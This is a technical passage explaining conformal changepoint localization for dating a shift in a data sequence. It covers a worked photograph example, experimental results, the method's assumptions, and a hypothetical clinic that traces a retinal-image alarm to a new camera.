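*Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) gives a confidence set for the date of the change, a list of positions in the sequence that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For each position t, the method tests the hypothesis that the change came immediately after case t. If it did, the order of the cases is arbitrary within each part, up to t and after t. The method shuffles the two parts separately many times and scores how plausible t is as the date under each arrangement. The p-value is the share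 of arrangements, including the real one, that make t look no more plausible than the real order does. The confidence set keeps every t with a p-value above 0.05.

An invented sequence of eight photographs shows why this works. A classifier labels the first four old (O) and the last four new (N), giving OOOONNNN. Let t be the number of photographs before the supposed change. For t = 4, shuffling within the two halves changes nothing, so the p-value is 1. For t = 1, the seven photographs after the supposed change are OOONNNN. They have 35 possible orders, and only the real one puts all the old photographs first, which makes a later change fit perfectly. The p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, so the method excludes t = 1. For t = 2 there are 15 orders, and the p-value of 0.067 is too high to exclude it. By symmetry, the 95% confidence set is t = 2 to 6.

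Longer sequences give much narrower confidence sets. Hore and Ramdas assembled 800 greyscale images from DomainNet, of which the first 350 were photographs and the rest sketches. They trained a network on 2,000 other labelled images to distinguish the two styles, and based the score on its log-odds. The 95% confidence set for the change point contained only positions 350 and 351. With 1,000 film reviews, of which the first 400 were positive and the rest negative, the set was 400 to 401. When the share of positive reviews fell only from 60% to 40%, the set was 326 to 463.

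The set contains the true position of the change with at least 95% probability for any sample size, any two distributions and any score, so a poor classifier widens the set but doesn't invalidate it. The guarantee requires that there is exactly one change, that the cases before it are independent of those after it, and that the cases within each part are exchangeable. The set does not establish that a change occurred. If nothing changed, each position has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set, so a set that covers nearly the whole sequence is a reason to doubt the alarm.

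Monitoring can break these conditions. The guarantee applies to a stretch of data whose end doesn't depend on its contents, but a stretch that ends at an alarm ends on cases that happened to look new. If cases are independent, the monitor can run on half of the patients, leaving the other half for dating the change. Hore and Ramdas note that existing methods for dating a change after an online alarm need stronger assumptions, such as known families of distributions before and after the change.

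Correlated cases are the other difficulty. If cases more than m positions apart are independent and the sequence is stationary before and after the change, the method stays valid when it uses only every (m + 1)th case, counting outwards from t. A clinic that uses one camera for sessions of 100 patients would then have about eight usable cases out of 800, so its set would be as wide as the one for OOOONNNN. If there are several changes, the proposed method first splits the sequence into segments with one change each, and its guarantee then holds only for large samples.

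If a hospital has no labelled examples of the new inputs, it can learn the score from the odd-numbered cases and use the even-numbered ones to estimate when the inputs changed.

### From an alarm to a named cause

In a hypothetical example, a test on embeddings raises an alarm for a clinic's latest 600 retinal photographs, one per patient.

1. **Rule out the software.** The clinic embeds its fixed set of test images again and gets the same vectors as before, so the encoder has not changed. File formats and image sizes are also the same.
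2. **Split the patients.** It puts 300 of the 600 aside.
3. **Read the top cases.** A domain classifier ranks the other 300. A reader who doesn't know the ranking notices a green tint in most of the top thirty and in none of the random reference photographs. The file headers show that nearly all the tinted ones came from one room.
4. **Date the change.** The confidence set covers 3 to 5 March. The maintenance log records a new camera in that room on 4 March.
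5. **Write down the prediction.** The new camera's photographs are greener than the reference, and without them the window matches it.
6. **Test it on the patients put aside.** A single test of colour balance, chosen in advance, rejects at the 0.05 level. The embedding test also rejects on all 300 photographs, but not after the clinic removes the 60 from the new camera.

Removing photographs also reduces the test's power, so the clinic repeats step 6, this time removing 60 random photographs from the other cameras. If the test still rejects, the smaller sample isn't the reason the alarm disappeared. If the test had rejected even without the new camera's photographs, the clinic would have another cause to find.

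The date, the tint and the removal test all point to the camera, but they can't distinguish a change in the camera from a change in the patients it photographed. If that room also began to see children in March, removing its images from the window would remove both changes. Photographing the same thirty patients with the old and new cameras would separate the two effects.
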